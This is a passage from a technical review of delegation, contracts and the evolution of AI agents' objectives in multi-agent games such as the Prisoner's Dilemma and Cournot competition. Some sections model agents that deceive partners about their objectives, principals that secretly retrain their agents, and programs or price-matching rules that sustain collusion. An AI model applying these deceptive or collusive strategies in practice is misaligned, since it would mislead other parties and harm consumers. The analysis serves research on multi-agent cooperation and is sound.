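A designer can choose a point between these extremes by changing the penalty for exploiting a cooperator. Reducing it from 2 to 10/9 raises the matcher's threshold from 50 to 90 per cent, so a rival could get at most about 3.1 by defecting part of the time. But two learners that both start out cooperating less than 90 per cent of the time would then end in mutual defection.

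### When the choice of objectives is too narrow

Earlier work on delegation had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) studied company owners who choose what to reward their managers for. Fershtman and Judd's managers compete by choosing how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises (Cournot competition). The owners can reward them only for a mixture of profit and revenue.

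Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both managers are rewarded for profit alone, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one owner also rewards revenue, its manager produces more, and the rival manager's best response is to produce less. Both owners therefore have an incentive to reward revenue. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, 28 per cent less than if both had rewarded profit alone.

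Polo and Tedeschi explain why the result differs from the 1991 theorem. An owner chooses its manager's contract knowing how the rival manager will respond. When rewards depend only on profit and revenue, each manager always cuts output by half a unit for each unit the other firm adds. An owner can change how much its manager produces overall but not this response, which makes expansion attractive to the other firm.

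If pay can also depend on the rival's profit, owners can change how their managers respond to the rival's output. Polo and Tedeschi showed that owners can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. In the numerical example, joint profit is highest when each firm produces 1/8 and earns 1/32. To sustain this, each manager must match any increase in the other's output, so that neither owner gains by expanding. A contract that pays revenue, minus twice the costs, minus three times the rival's profit makes managers do this. It also has the matcher's weakness, because two managers who copy each other could settle on any common output.

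Customers pay higher prices when the owners cooperate. The price is 3/4 when the firms maximise joint profit, 2/3 when both managers are rewarded for profit alone, and 3/5 under Fershtman and Judd's contracts.

A wider choice of objectives also brings more equilibria. Polo and Tedeschi consider multiple equilibria widespread in delegation games, and attribute the single equilibrium in Fershtman and Judd's model to its strong restrictions on contracts. Richer objectives therefore make good outcomes possible, but the principals may still need a way to coordinate on one.

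### Hidden contracts and secret changes

Michael Katz (1991) showed that these results depend on whether others can see the contracts. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, summarise his finding that if nobody else can see them, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegation as without it. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one such outcome, so hidden contracts leave the principals with mutual defection.

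A contract that the parties can secretly renegotiate is hardly better than a hidden one, because the rival can't react to a change it doesn't see. Merzoni notes, for example, that an owner under Fershtman and Judd's contracts would like to return secretly to rewarding profit. If rivals expect that, the published contract has no effect on them. Similarly, a principal that publishes its agent's objective and then quietly retrains the agent benefits because its rivals can't react to the change.

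Some obstacles to renegotiation can restore the commitment. Polo and Tedeschi proved that published contracts keep their full effect if secret side payments waste some money and larger payments waste more. Even a slight loss is enough, because a principal can write a contract with a sharp kink at the intended outcome, which makes any other outcome too expensive to arrange.

Merzoni considered renegotiation that remains visible. Each manager accepts a contract that covers his minimum pay only if both firms restrict output. If one owner switches to a more aggressive contract, the rival manager can no longer expect his minimum pay and demands new terms, so both firms renegotiate before producing. The owner gains nothing by deviating, and joint profit maximisation becomes an equilibrium, although the low-profit equilibrium remains possible.

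Koçkesen and Ok found that hidden contracts can still matter if others can see that a principal has hired a delegate. In their example, one player makes an offer that the other accepts or rejects. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder acting for itself would accept the low offer, so the proposer would make it.

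Suppose the responder can pay for a delegate with either of two contracts. A tough contract rewards the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract rewards it for accepting either. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. A delegate on a weak contract would accept the low offer, so the responder would do better to save the fee. The proposer can therefore infer that the contract is probably tough and make the high offer. But if the proposer thinks there is at least a 1 in 5 chance that the contract is weak, the low offer is still a best reply. So there are also equilibria in which the responder hires no delegate, and ruling them out requires the proposer to infer from the hiring of a delegate that the contract is probably tough.

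This argument depends on one player moving before the other. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) gave an earlier example of such a game. Koçkesen and Ok's general result also requires the game without delegates to have a Nash equilibrium that the delegating player prefers to the usual outcome. The one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, so merely seeing that a player has a delegate doesn't help there.

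### Contracts and programs that depend on one another

A principal could also make its agent's instructions depend directly on the other principal's contract. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, showed that such contracts can support a wide range of outcomes even when principals can't observe everything their agents do, which removes the objection about moral hazard. Merzoni explains that these contracts work by requiring the agent to punish the other side if it has chosen a contract that doesn't lead to the highest joint payoff.

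Such contracts are circular, because each is defined in terms of the other. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, solved this by writing contracts in a formal language and giving each text a numerical code. Contracts can then refer to each other's codes and to their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both principals could use a contract that instructs the agent to cooperate if the other contract is identical and to defect otherwise. A principal that submits a different contract faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

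Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) had described the same idea using computer programs that can read each other, and called the result a program equilibrium. Szentes's *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (2015) reports that Tennenholtz could support any outcome in which each player gets at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to outcomes in which players coordinate their random choices. For example, the principals could agree to a lottery between mutual cooperation and one exploiting the other, with average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. Programs that can read each other can therefore replace trust, but they don't determine how the principals divide the gains.

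A requirement that the programs be identical is also brittle, because two firms that write their own software would fail it over a trivial difference. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. The small chance of cooperating without simulating keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. At ε = 1 per cent, they cooperate after an average of about 100 nested simulations. Against a program that always defects, the principal's payoff is only 0.01 per round lower than if its own program had defected too.

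Both approaches require proof that the program shown is the one that will act. Exact comparison has one advantage for neural networks, because two principals can check that they are using the same model file without understanding how the model works.

Conditional contracts also make it easy for sellers to collude. Szentes gives the example of shops that promise to match a competitor's price. Competitors then gain little by cutting prices, even though the promise sounds good for customers. A 1991 study by Hess and Gerstner found that the supermarket chain Winn Dixie's price-matching policy led to coordinated prices and left consumers worse off. Szentes therefore argues for banning contracts that depend on competitors' contracts.

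### When the users' agents learn

A learning agent can respond to a partner's objective without seeing it, because the objective affects the partner's behaviour. Kolumbus and Nisan studied the resulting game between users of regret-minimising agents, and asked whether users should report their preferences honestly to their own agents. After each user reports, the agents play for a long time, and each user receives its true average payoff.

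The game below, with the row user's payoff first, has the same incentives as one of their examples.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is the dominant strategy for the row agent. If both users report honestly, the row agent learns to play Bottom, the column agent learns to play Left, and each user gets a payoff of 2. The row user would prefer Top and Right, where their payoff is 3, but their agent will not stay at Top while Bottom has a higher payoff.

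If the row user reports that Top and Left is worth 5 instead of 1, the agents no longer have a stable pair of fixed actions. In the long run, the row agent plays Top half the time, and the column agent plays Left a quarter of the time. The row user's true average payoff rises to 3, and the column user's to 2.5. The column user can then gain by reporting a value just under 4 for Top and Left, where its true payoff is 3. As the row user's report gets larger and the column user's gets closer to 4, play approaches Top and Right, where the true payoffs are 3 and 4, and both users do better than if they had both reported truthfully.

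Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a user with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport whenever it would benefit from committing to an action before the other player chose, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would not benefit from committing, because it would get 0 by committing to cooperate and 1 by committing to defect, and it already gets 1 without commitment.

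In Cournot competition, both users end up worse off when both misreport. With the numbers used above, suppose one firm tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8 instead of 1/2. Its agent then produces 1/4 instead of 1/6, and the rival's agent learns to cut its output to 1/8. The misreporting firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32, while its rival's falls to 1/64. But the rival can misreport too. In equilibrium, both firms report a cost of 2/5 and earn 1/50, less than the 1/36 from honest reports, as in Fershtman and Judd's model. Honest reports are an equilibrium only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or if neither has any production costs.

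If one user secretly replaces a matcher with a selfish agent, the other user's matcher learns to defect in response, so the long-run payoff from cheating is only 1. Simple cheating therefore fails even if nobody can observe the objectives. But a user can cheat successfully with a subtler replacement, such as an agent that prefers defecting against a cooperator by 1 point and cooperating with a defector by 9. Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis of games without stable fixed actions implies that this agent would cooperate half the time in the long run and the matcher 90 per cent of the time. The cheating user would get 3.2 on average and the other user only 1.6.

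Whether users would find such objectives and which objectives spread when people copy the successful ones are separate questions. A designer who tests a matcher only against partners that always cooperate or always defect would miss this weakness.

### When honest instructions are best

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general measure of a user's temptation to misreport to their agent. The agent turns the user's report into an action, so the user can obtain only the actions that some report would produce. The measure, called within-range regret, is the best payoff among those actions minus the payoff from the action that an honest report produces. Dube proved that this equals the most the user can gain by misreporting.

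Choosing a report amounts to choosing one of the actions the agent can be steered to, so honest reporting is best exactly when an honest report already leads to the best of those actions. An agent can meet this condition and still be a poor agent. If it ignores its user and always takes the same poor action, it has no within-range regret, because no other report would lead to a better action.

Dube's result assumes the other agents' behaviour is fixed, so it does not by itself cover gains from changing what they learn. In the Cournot example, if the rival kept producing 1/6, a firm that reported a cost of 3/8 would lower its profit from about 0.028 to 0.024. Its agent has no regret in that sense, yet misreporting raises the firm's profit once the rival's agent adapts. A designer who wants honest reports from the users of learning agents therefore has to calculate regret with the other agents'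 adjustments included.

The measure has a consequence for anyone who limits what agents may do, for example with a spending cap or a safety filter. Dube proved that no limit can have all three of these properties if the user has a single best reachable action:

- After an honest report, the agent takes an action other than the user's best one.
- Honest reporting is still the user's best choice.
- The user's best action is still reachable through some report.

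One example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The user values the item at 200, and the only competing bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The best bid is 100, which yields an average surplus of 33.3. Dube's cap leaves the first 40 of a bid unchanged and reduces the rest by 60 per cent, so if the user reports the value honestly, the agent bids 64 and the average surplus is 29.0. If the user claims a value of 380, the agent tries to bid 190, the cap reduces this to 100, and the user gets the full 33.3.

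The designer could instead have the agent choose the best bid from those up to 64, which would be 64. The honest user loses 4.3 in both cases, but with the filter, the user can recover the loss by exaggerating. Building the limit into the agent's choice rules out the better bid, so no false report can improve the result. A designer who needs the limit to hold, and wants to keep learning what users really want, should build it into the choice.

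Dube tested the filter on 25 language models from five providers. Dube instructed the models to maximise the client's surplus but did not tell them about the cap. With every model, clients could gain by exaggerating their value, by 76 per cent on average for the largest group of models. However, 17 of the models made the same rational bids for every report, so the result comes mainly from the arithmetic of the cap. Dube imposed the cap from outside, and the experiment did not measure the models' own safety training.

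Limits that look harmless for each user can also prevent cooperation. In another of Dube's examples, two agents play a Stag Hunt in which hare always yields 3, while stag yields 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. If honest reports currently lead both agents to choose hare, each user's best reply is hare, so a rule that removes stag appears to harm neither user. But the rule also removes the equilibrium in which both choose stag, so the highest total the users can reach in equilibrium falls from 8 to 6. A designer who checks a limit against current behaviour alone can therefore ban an action that is useful only when both agents adopt it.

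## Which objectives survive when more successful ones spread

An objective can become common even if no principal works out that it is the best choice. If principals switch from agents that earn them little to agents that earn more, the successful agents' objectives spread. Economists model this process with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, objectives determine how agents behave, that behaviour determines the principals' payoffs, and objectives with above-average payoffs become more common.

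The approach applies to software agents if vendors copy, replace or retrain them according to what each one earns for its own principal. An objective also has to stay in place long enough for the agent to learn from it and for the results to show. Retraining that changes only an agent's behaviour does not select among objectives. Cooperation is easier to reach when one designer keeps whichever objectives raise the whole group's reward, as in Wang and colleagues' evolutionary search, than when agents compete on their own results.

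Objectives that spread can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a population contains unconditional altruists and selfish agents, who meet at random to play the running Prisoner's Dilemma. If a share *s* of the population is selfish, a selfish agent earns 4 − 3*s* on average and an altruist earns 3 − 3*s*. The selfish agents always earn 1 more, so they take over, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1.

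### Newcomers that recognise each other

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya asked which outcomes survive if any objective can appear. In their model, agents meet at random in pairs, play a symmetric game, and reach an equilibrium given their objectives. A population is stable if all the objectives in it earn the same average payoff and a small enough group of newcomers would not earn more than the incumbents in any equilibrium where the incumbents treat each other almost as they did before.

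If agents can observe each other's objectives, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give two agents a higher payoff if both used it. For example, in a population of selfish agents that always defect, each earns 1 per encounter. A few newcomers could then enter who defect against the incumbents but cooperate with each other. If the newcomers make up a share ε of the population, they earn 1 against incumbents and 3 against each other, for an average of 1 + 2ε. The incumbents still earn 1, so the newcomers' share grows, which increases their lead.

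Economists call this argument the secret handshake, after a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson in which newcomers recognise each other by a signal that incumbents miss. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) point out in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* that the handshake in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model isn't really secret. The incumbents can see that they are facing a newcomer, but their objective gives them no reason to act differently. The newcomers' objective can be as simple as indifference between all outcomes. An indifferent agent has no reason to avoid any action, so this pattern of behaviour is one of its possible equilibria.

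The same newcomers can't invade a population that already cooperates, because they can't earn more than 3 from each other. But the cooperators also have to resist defectors. Altruists can't, and the matcher described earlier can lose to an agent that defects slightly less than half the time. An agent that counts its principal's payoff only up to 3 can resist defectors, because a newcomer that sometimes defects earns at most 1 from it.

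### Objectives that depend on who the partner is

In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, agents' objectives depend only on what both players do. Herold and Kuzmics changed only this assumption, letting an agent's objective also depend on its partner's objective. They found that any symmetric outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than its minmax payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

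Suppose the incumbents cooperate with each other only 10 per cent of the time, which earns them 1.2, and defect against everyone else. Newcomers that cooperate among themselves still earn at most 1 from incumbents, so a small group of them falls behind and dies out. Defecting against outsiders can therefore keep a very inefficient outcome stable. It can't protect mutual defection in the same way, because incumbents that always defect already treat each other as badly as they could treat a newcomer.

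Herold and Kuzmics note the similarity to Kalai and colleagues' programs, which can also enforce many outcomes by punishing any program other than the expected one. A vendor could build such an agent by having it cooperate only with agents of the same make. Observability would then help keep that make on the market, but would not ensure that the agents cooperate well.

### Hidden and partly visible objectives

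If nobody can observe objectives, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the principals' true payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hidden defector in a population of cooperators earns 4 and spreads. In a population of defectors, newcomers can't tell whom to cooperate with. If they always cooperate, they earn only 3ε, where ε is their share of the population. While they are rare, this is less than the 1 that defectors earn from each other, so mutual defection is stable. Any objective that makes agents defect against each other earns the same, so the surviving objectives need not all be selfish.

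Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also considered agents that each observe their partner's objective with probability *p*. A stable outcome in which agents don't randomise must still be efficient if *p* is close to 1 and a Nash equilibrium if *p* is close to 0. But some games have no outcome that is safe from every kind of newcomer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose newcomers cooperate when they recognise each other and defect otherwise. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates with probability *p*, so they earn 1 + 2*p* from each other and 1 from incumbents that always defect. Mutual defection is therefore unstable for any *p* above 0. Now suppose the incumbents cooperate unless they recognise a defector. A defector earns more than the incumbents if *p* is below 1/3, the same threshold as for a principal that secretly replaces a matcher.

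At *p* = 0.2, newcomers can undermine both mutual defection and mutual cooperation. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) attributes this difficulty to the tension between observable objectives, which push towards efficiency, and hidden ones, which push towards Nash equilibrium.

Agents might instead always see each other's objectives, but with some error. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) studies agents whose objectives add a bonus or penalty to one of two actions, and who observe both their own objective and their partner's with slight noise. A cooperating population can then persist in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the gain from defecting is smaller against a cooperator than against a defector. In the running game the gain is 1 in both cases, so the condition narrowly fails. It would hold if the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead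 of 3.

### Homo moralis

Hidden objectives lead to the Nash equilibrium if agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, dropped the assumption of random meetings and found that an objective other than selfishness can then survive even if nobody can observe it. Write π(*x*, *y*) for an agent's payoff when it uses strategy *x* and its partner uses *y*. The objective is

*u* = (1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*)

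The term π(*x*, *x*) is the payoff the agent would get if its partner acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality and an agent with this objective *homo moralis*. The agent is selfish at κ = 0, and at κ = 1 it follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everyone to act. The moral player that researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate had an objective of this type.

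In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities of cooperating. Then π(*x*, *y*) is 1 − *x* + 3*y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is 1 + 2*x*. The slope of the objective with respect to *x* is

−(1 − κ) + 2κ = 3κ − 1

Cooperation is therefore dominant if κ is above 1/3.

The degree of morality that survives depends on how much more often agents meet their own kind than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ. It is the probability that an incumbent meets another incumbent, minus the probability that a newcomer meets one, as newcomers become very rare. When newcomers are that rare, incumbents meet almost only incumbents, so σ is the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer. If meetings are random, σ is 0.

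A rare newcomer that plays *x* in a population that plays *y* therefore earns

(1 − σ) · π(*x*, *y*) + σ · π(*x*, *x*)

This is the homo moralis objective with σ in place of κ. If the incumbents' degree of morality equals σ, they already use the strategy that would earn a rare newcomer the most. A newcomer can at best match them by doing the same. If the incumbents' objective leads to some other strategy, a newcomer committed to a better one can invade. (The proof requires certain best strategies to be unique.)

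Suppose σ = 0.4 and the incumbents cooperate. A rare defector earns 4 in 60 per cent of its encounters and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.8. The cooperators earn 3, so the defector dies out. At σ = 0.25, the defector would average 3.25 and spread.

Alger and Weibull calculated σ for several settings. It is 1/2 for full siblings who each take their values from a randomly chosen parent, and 1/4 for half-siblings. If business graduates learn their values at school, σ equals the share who go into partnership with a former schoolmate, provided the others find partners at random. The pattern might be similar for agents if each firm gave all its agents the same objective and those agents often dealt with each other.

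Mixing can undo this advantage. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) models a population in which migration between generations determines whether selfish or other-regarding preferences win. Likewise, a moral objective that survives in a marketplace could start to lose if the marketplace began matching agents at random. At σ = 0.4, the moral objective survives because its average payoff is high enough, but a moral agent's principal still gets 0 from each encounter with a defector.

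### How morality differs from altruism

An altruist that adds a fraction α of its partner's payoff to its own cooperates in the running game if α is above 1/3, the same threshold as for homo moralis's κ. The two can behave differently in other games, because an altruist considers how its action affects its partner, while homo moralis considers what would happen if its partner did the same.

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If its partner defects, an altruist values cooperating at 3α and defecting at 1 + α, so it cooperates only if α is above 1/2. With the same partner, Homo moralis values cooperating at 4κ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates only if κ is above 1/4.

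Homo moralis does badly in tasks that require partners to act differently. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. Suppose two agents get 0.5 each if both take action A and nothing if both take B. If they choose differently, the agent that takes A gets 2 and the one that takes B gets 1. In a population where everyone takes A, a selfish visitor takes B because it gets 1 instead of 0.5. An altruist that weighs both payoffs equally also takes B, and in both cases the partner gets 2.

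A fully moral visitor chooses the strategy that would be best if both agents used it, which is to take A 60 per cent of the time. Its partner then gets only 1.1 on average. Alger and Weibull suggest randomly assigning roles first, so that agents can follow a rule such as "take A in role 1 and B in role 2". Each agent would then average 1.5, and a fully moral agent would follow the rule.

### Why distorted objectives can pay

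Alger and Weibull's moral agents survive even when other agents cannot observe their objectives. When agents can observe objectives, many other departures from the true payoff become profitable, as Heifetz and colleagues explain. A distorted objective affects an agent's true payoff directly, through its own actions, and indirectly, through the other side's response. Near the best action, a small distortion barely lowers the payoff directly, but the response can raise it by much more.

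In the Cournot example from the previous section, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2. If one firm's agent has an objective that understates the firm's unit cost by 0.01, the agent produces slightly more. The firm's profit would fall by 0.09 per cent if the rival's output stayed the same. But the rival's agent cuts its output in response, and the firm's profit rises by 1.9 per cent.

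Heifetz and colleagues showed in a companion paper that some distortion is beneficial in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions. Their 2007 paper gives conditions under which the population ends up with a single objective, whatever mix of objectives it starts with. One way to find this objective is to repeatedly discard any objective that does worse than some alternative against every remaining objective, until only one is left. In the Cournot example, the surviving objective understates the cost by 0.1, as principals do when they choose the reported costs deliberately, so each firm again earns 1/50.

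This outcome is inefficient for the firms, even though agents can observe each other's objectives. It survives because the model allows only one kind of distortion. If objectives could take any form, newcomers could produce 1/5 against incumbents, as the incumbents do, and 1/8 against each other. They would earn 1/50 against incumbents and 1/32 against each other, so they would invade.

### The cost of complicated behaviour

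Newcomers that use the secret handshake have to recognise their partner and switch between two ways of playing. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this extra complexity can stop them from spreading. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose it lowers their payoff by 0.02 per encounter. The newcomers then earn 0.98 + 2ε, where ε is their share of the population. This exceeds the defectors' 1 only if ε is over 1 per cent. A smaller group dies out, and mutual defection survives.

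The paper also reconsiders an older finding that altruism or spite can be stable. In the games behind that finding, each player chooses how much to do of something that helps or harms the other. Altruistic objectives evolve when the action helps the other player, and spiteful ones when it harms them. This assumes that every agent works out its best reply to the other's known objective. An agent that always takes the same action isn't influenced by the other's objective, and if such agents can enter the population, altruism and spite are no longer the only possible survivors. In a single game, if working out replies lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, only agents that always take the Nash equilibrium action survive.

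An agent that plays many games has a reason to keep a general objective, because one weight on other agents' payoffs can guide its behaviour in all of them. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate action for each game. The researchers simulated populations that played two games and penalized each agent for every game-specific setting it used. When this penalty was high enough, agents with a single weight took over, provided that the effects on others were strong in at least one game and neither game was too rare.

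These agents were altruistic when most games involved helping, and they reached the highest welfare in the simulations. When most games involved harm, they were spiteful and welfare was close to the lowest. A minority of games with strong effects could determine the weight that agents applied to both kinds of game.

The paper acknowledges that the complexity penalty needed may look unrealistically large. It suggests that reinforcement-learning agents could still develop altruism or spite in a similar way. Designers often penalise complex behaviour, and neural networks may favour simple functions even without a penalty. If so, the mix of training tasks could shape an agent's attitude to others even if its designer never set one.

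### Agents that deceive

When an objective helps an agent because others can see it, agents can also gain by faking it. An agent that looks like a cooperator but defects benefits from a cooperator's reputation without making the sacrifices cooperation requires. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve along with objectives.

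In one model, each agent has an objective and a level of sophistication, with a larger penalty for higher levels. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If it does, it sees its partner's objective and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. If deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they observe each other's objectives and play an equilibrium.

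Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception is. The reason is again the secret handshake. If the most sophisticated agents play inefficiently with each other, equally sophisticated newcomers can act just like them towards all existing agents but do better with each other.

An efficient outcome also has to survive deceivers. If a punishing action is available, the outcome is stable when the most a player could gain by deviating is less than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest value, across all levels of sophistication, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated agents.

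In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 1. Suppose there is only one higher level and it costs 0.6. If an agent at that level deceives cooperators half the time, the ratio is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. The deceiver averages 3.5 before the cost and 2.9 after it, less than the cooperators' 3. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the ratio drops to 0.75 and the deceiver earns 3.2 after the cost. Cooperation is then unstable, and mutual defection isn't stable either because it is inefficient. A platform could help by making objectives harder to fake, even if some fakes still got through.

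The result depends on equally sophisticated agents seeing each other's objectives perfectly. It also leaves out the cost of the handshake, which the paper on complexity costs raises as an objection.

### Agents that choose their partners

In all these models, chance or some fixed pattern determines who meets whom. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) instead lets agents leave one partner for another when both members of the new pair would prefer it. Partners can also agree on how to coordinate, including by lottery, as long as both want to keep to the agreement.

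If agents can observe objectives, selfish ones may lose because they can't sustain efficient play with each other. Agents that maximise the pair's total payoff can be exploited, because they don't care how it is divided. Suppose two agents each choose to work or rest. If only one works, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both work they get 2 each, and if both rest they get nothing. An agent that maximises the total will work indefinitely while a selfish partner rests. It has no reason to leave for a partner like itself, with whom it could take turns, because the total would still be 6.

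Wang and Wu identified two kinds of objective that avoid both problems, which they call "morally constrained selfish" and "parochial efficient". Morally constrained selfish agents put efficient play first and their own payoff second. If such an agent gets only 1 from the job, it can leave to pair with another of its kind, and the two can decide by lottery who works, which gives each an average of 3. Parochial efficient agents value only encounters with their own kind, and maximise the total payoff in those.

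When objectives are hidden, only the parochial objective keeps its advantage. A morally constrained agent considering a new partner must allow for the risk that the partner is not what it seems and will treat the agent worse. A parochial agent gets no value from partners of other kinds, so this risk doesn't deter it. Agents in the model have public labels, which become reliable indicators of each agent's kind when parochial agents look for their own kind. In every stable outcome, agents pair up within their own label, and play is efficient within any label that may include parochial agents.

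Parochial agents therefore earn at least as much on average as any competing kind. But their objective gives them no reason to work with outsiders, so a designer who wants different vendors' agents to cooperate would need another method.

### Selecting the objectives of learning agents

The models above mostly assume that agents quickly find an equilibrium for their objectives. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues also simulated the learning in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), and let the objectives that guided it compete. Two agents played a repeated game, each with a strategy that set its probability of cooperating after each possible result of the last round. An agent regularly tried a slight variation of its strategy and kept it if it scored better on its objective.

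Selfish learners scored strategies by their own payoff. Learners using the alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, mostly tried to raise the agents' total payoff when their payoffs were similar, and mostly tried to narrow the gap when their payoffs were far apart. These learners therefore needed to know their partner's payoff, but not its objective.

McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2. When both agents were selfish, only about 6 per cent of runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one agent used team learning, most runs ended in mutual cooperation. If both agents began by always defecting, they never moved away from mutual defection when both were selfish learners, but almost always did when one was a team learner.

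The team learner escapes mutual defection because the payoffs there are equal, so its goal is to raise the total. It starts to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff somewhat, and makes its cooperation depend on what its partner has done. Once its strategy makes cooperation the partner's most profitable response, a selfish partner learns to cooperate too. If the partner gets too far ahead, the team learner switches to its fairness goal, which limits the exploitation.

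Team learning also helped when the best plan was to take turns. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each agent 1, but agents that alternated between cooperating and defecting could average 1.25. Over 99 per cent of selfish pairs ended up with 1, while over 99 per cent of pairs with one team learner reached 1.25. In Stag Hunts, however, even two team learners could get stuck on mutual defection. Their payoffs are then equal, so they have no reason to change if neither can raise the total alone. In Dube's version, an agent that switches alone from hare to stag lowers the total from 6 to 3.

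When team learners are rare, they spread because they earn more on average than selfish agents. Almost all of them have selfish partners and reach cooperation, whereas most selfish agents are paired with each other and end up defecting. A selfish agent paired with a team learner also does well, but few selfish agents have such a partner.

Team learners routinely invaded selfish populations when objectives changed much more slowly than strategies, but selfish learning won when the two changed at a similar pace. This is probably because a team learner's early concessions lower its payoff immediately and benefit it only after its partner has adapted. A vendor that replaces agents after a few poor results could therefore end up with selfish ones, even if team learners would have earned more in the long run.

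## Objectives that make cooperation conditional on the other agent

When agents meet repeatedly, even a selfish one may have a reason to cooperate, because its partner can respond to its past actions. An agent in a repeated game is usually trained to maximise a sum of rewards over many rounds, with each round weighted by a factor δ relative to the one before. Suppose two agents in the running Prisoner's Dilemma use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until either agent defects and then defecting forever. A defector gains 1 immediately but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. These losses total 2δ/(1 − δ) when discounted to the round of the defection, so they at least cancel the gain if δ is at least 1/3.

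No punishment can be harsher, since an agent can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. If a designer gives two agents a δ below 1/3, no threat can keep them cooperating in every round. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, requires the same minimum δ in this game but is more forgiving. An agent that defects once against it and then cooperates gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, after which cooperation resumes.

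### Why learners may not find the cooperative equilibrium

Repetition makes many other outcomes stable too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general version of a result game theorists had long known informally. If two players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium. In the running game, the players could average 3 each, 3.5 and 1.5, or only 1.2 each. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ.

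Learning agents often end up defecting against each other. Suppose two agents remember the last round but start out cooperating half the time regardless of what happened in it. Neither yet responds to the other's behaviour, so defecting earns 1 more per round with no later loss, and the first updates make both agents defect more. A threat can influence an agent only after its partner has learned to carry it out. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) noted that giving agents a memory doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both always defect, and found that this equilibrium can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative ones, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory. The Q-learners that Meylahn and Schäfer studied avoid it only for some payoffs and learning parameters. Researchers have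 therefore built agents to respond to their partner's behaviour from the start, instead of waiting for them to learn to do so.

### Recognising defection in a Markov game

An agent playing tit-for-tat needs to know whether its partner defected, but few Markov games have an explicit "defect" action. In Coins, a common test game, two agents move around a small grid where coins in each agent's colour appear. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A step to the left could be towards either agent's coin.

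Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative pair of policies on the sum of both agents' rewards and a selfish pair on each agent's own reward. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts with the cooperative policy. After each step, it estimates how much more reward its partner can expect from the action it took than from the action the cooperative policy would have chosen, and adds this gain to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than a chosen multiple of what it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

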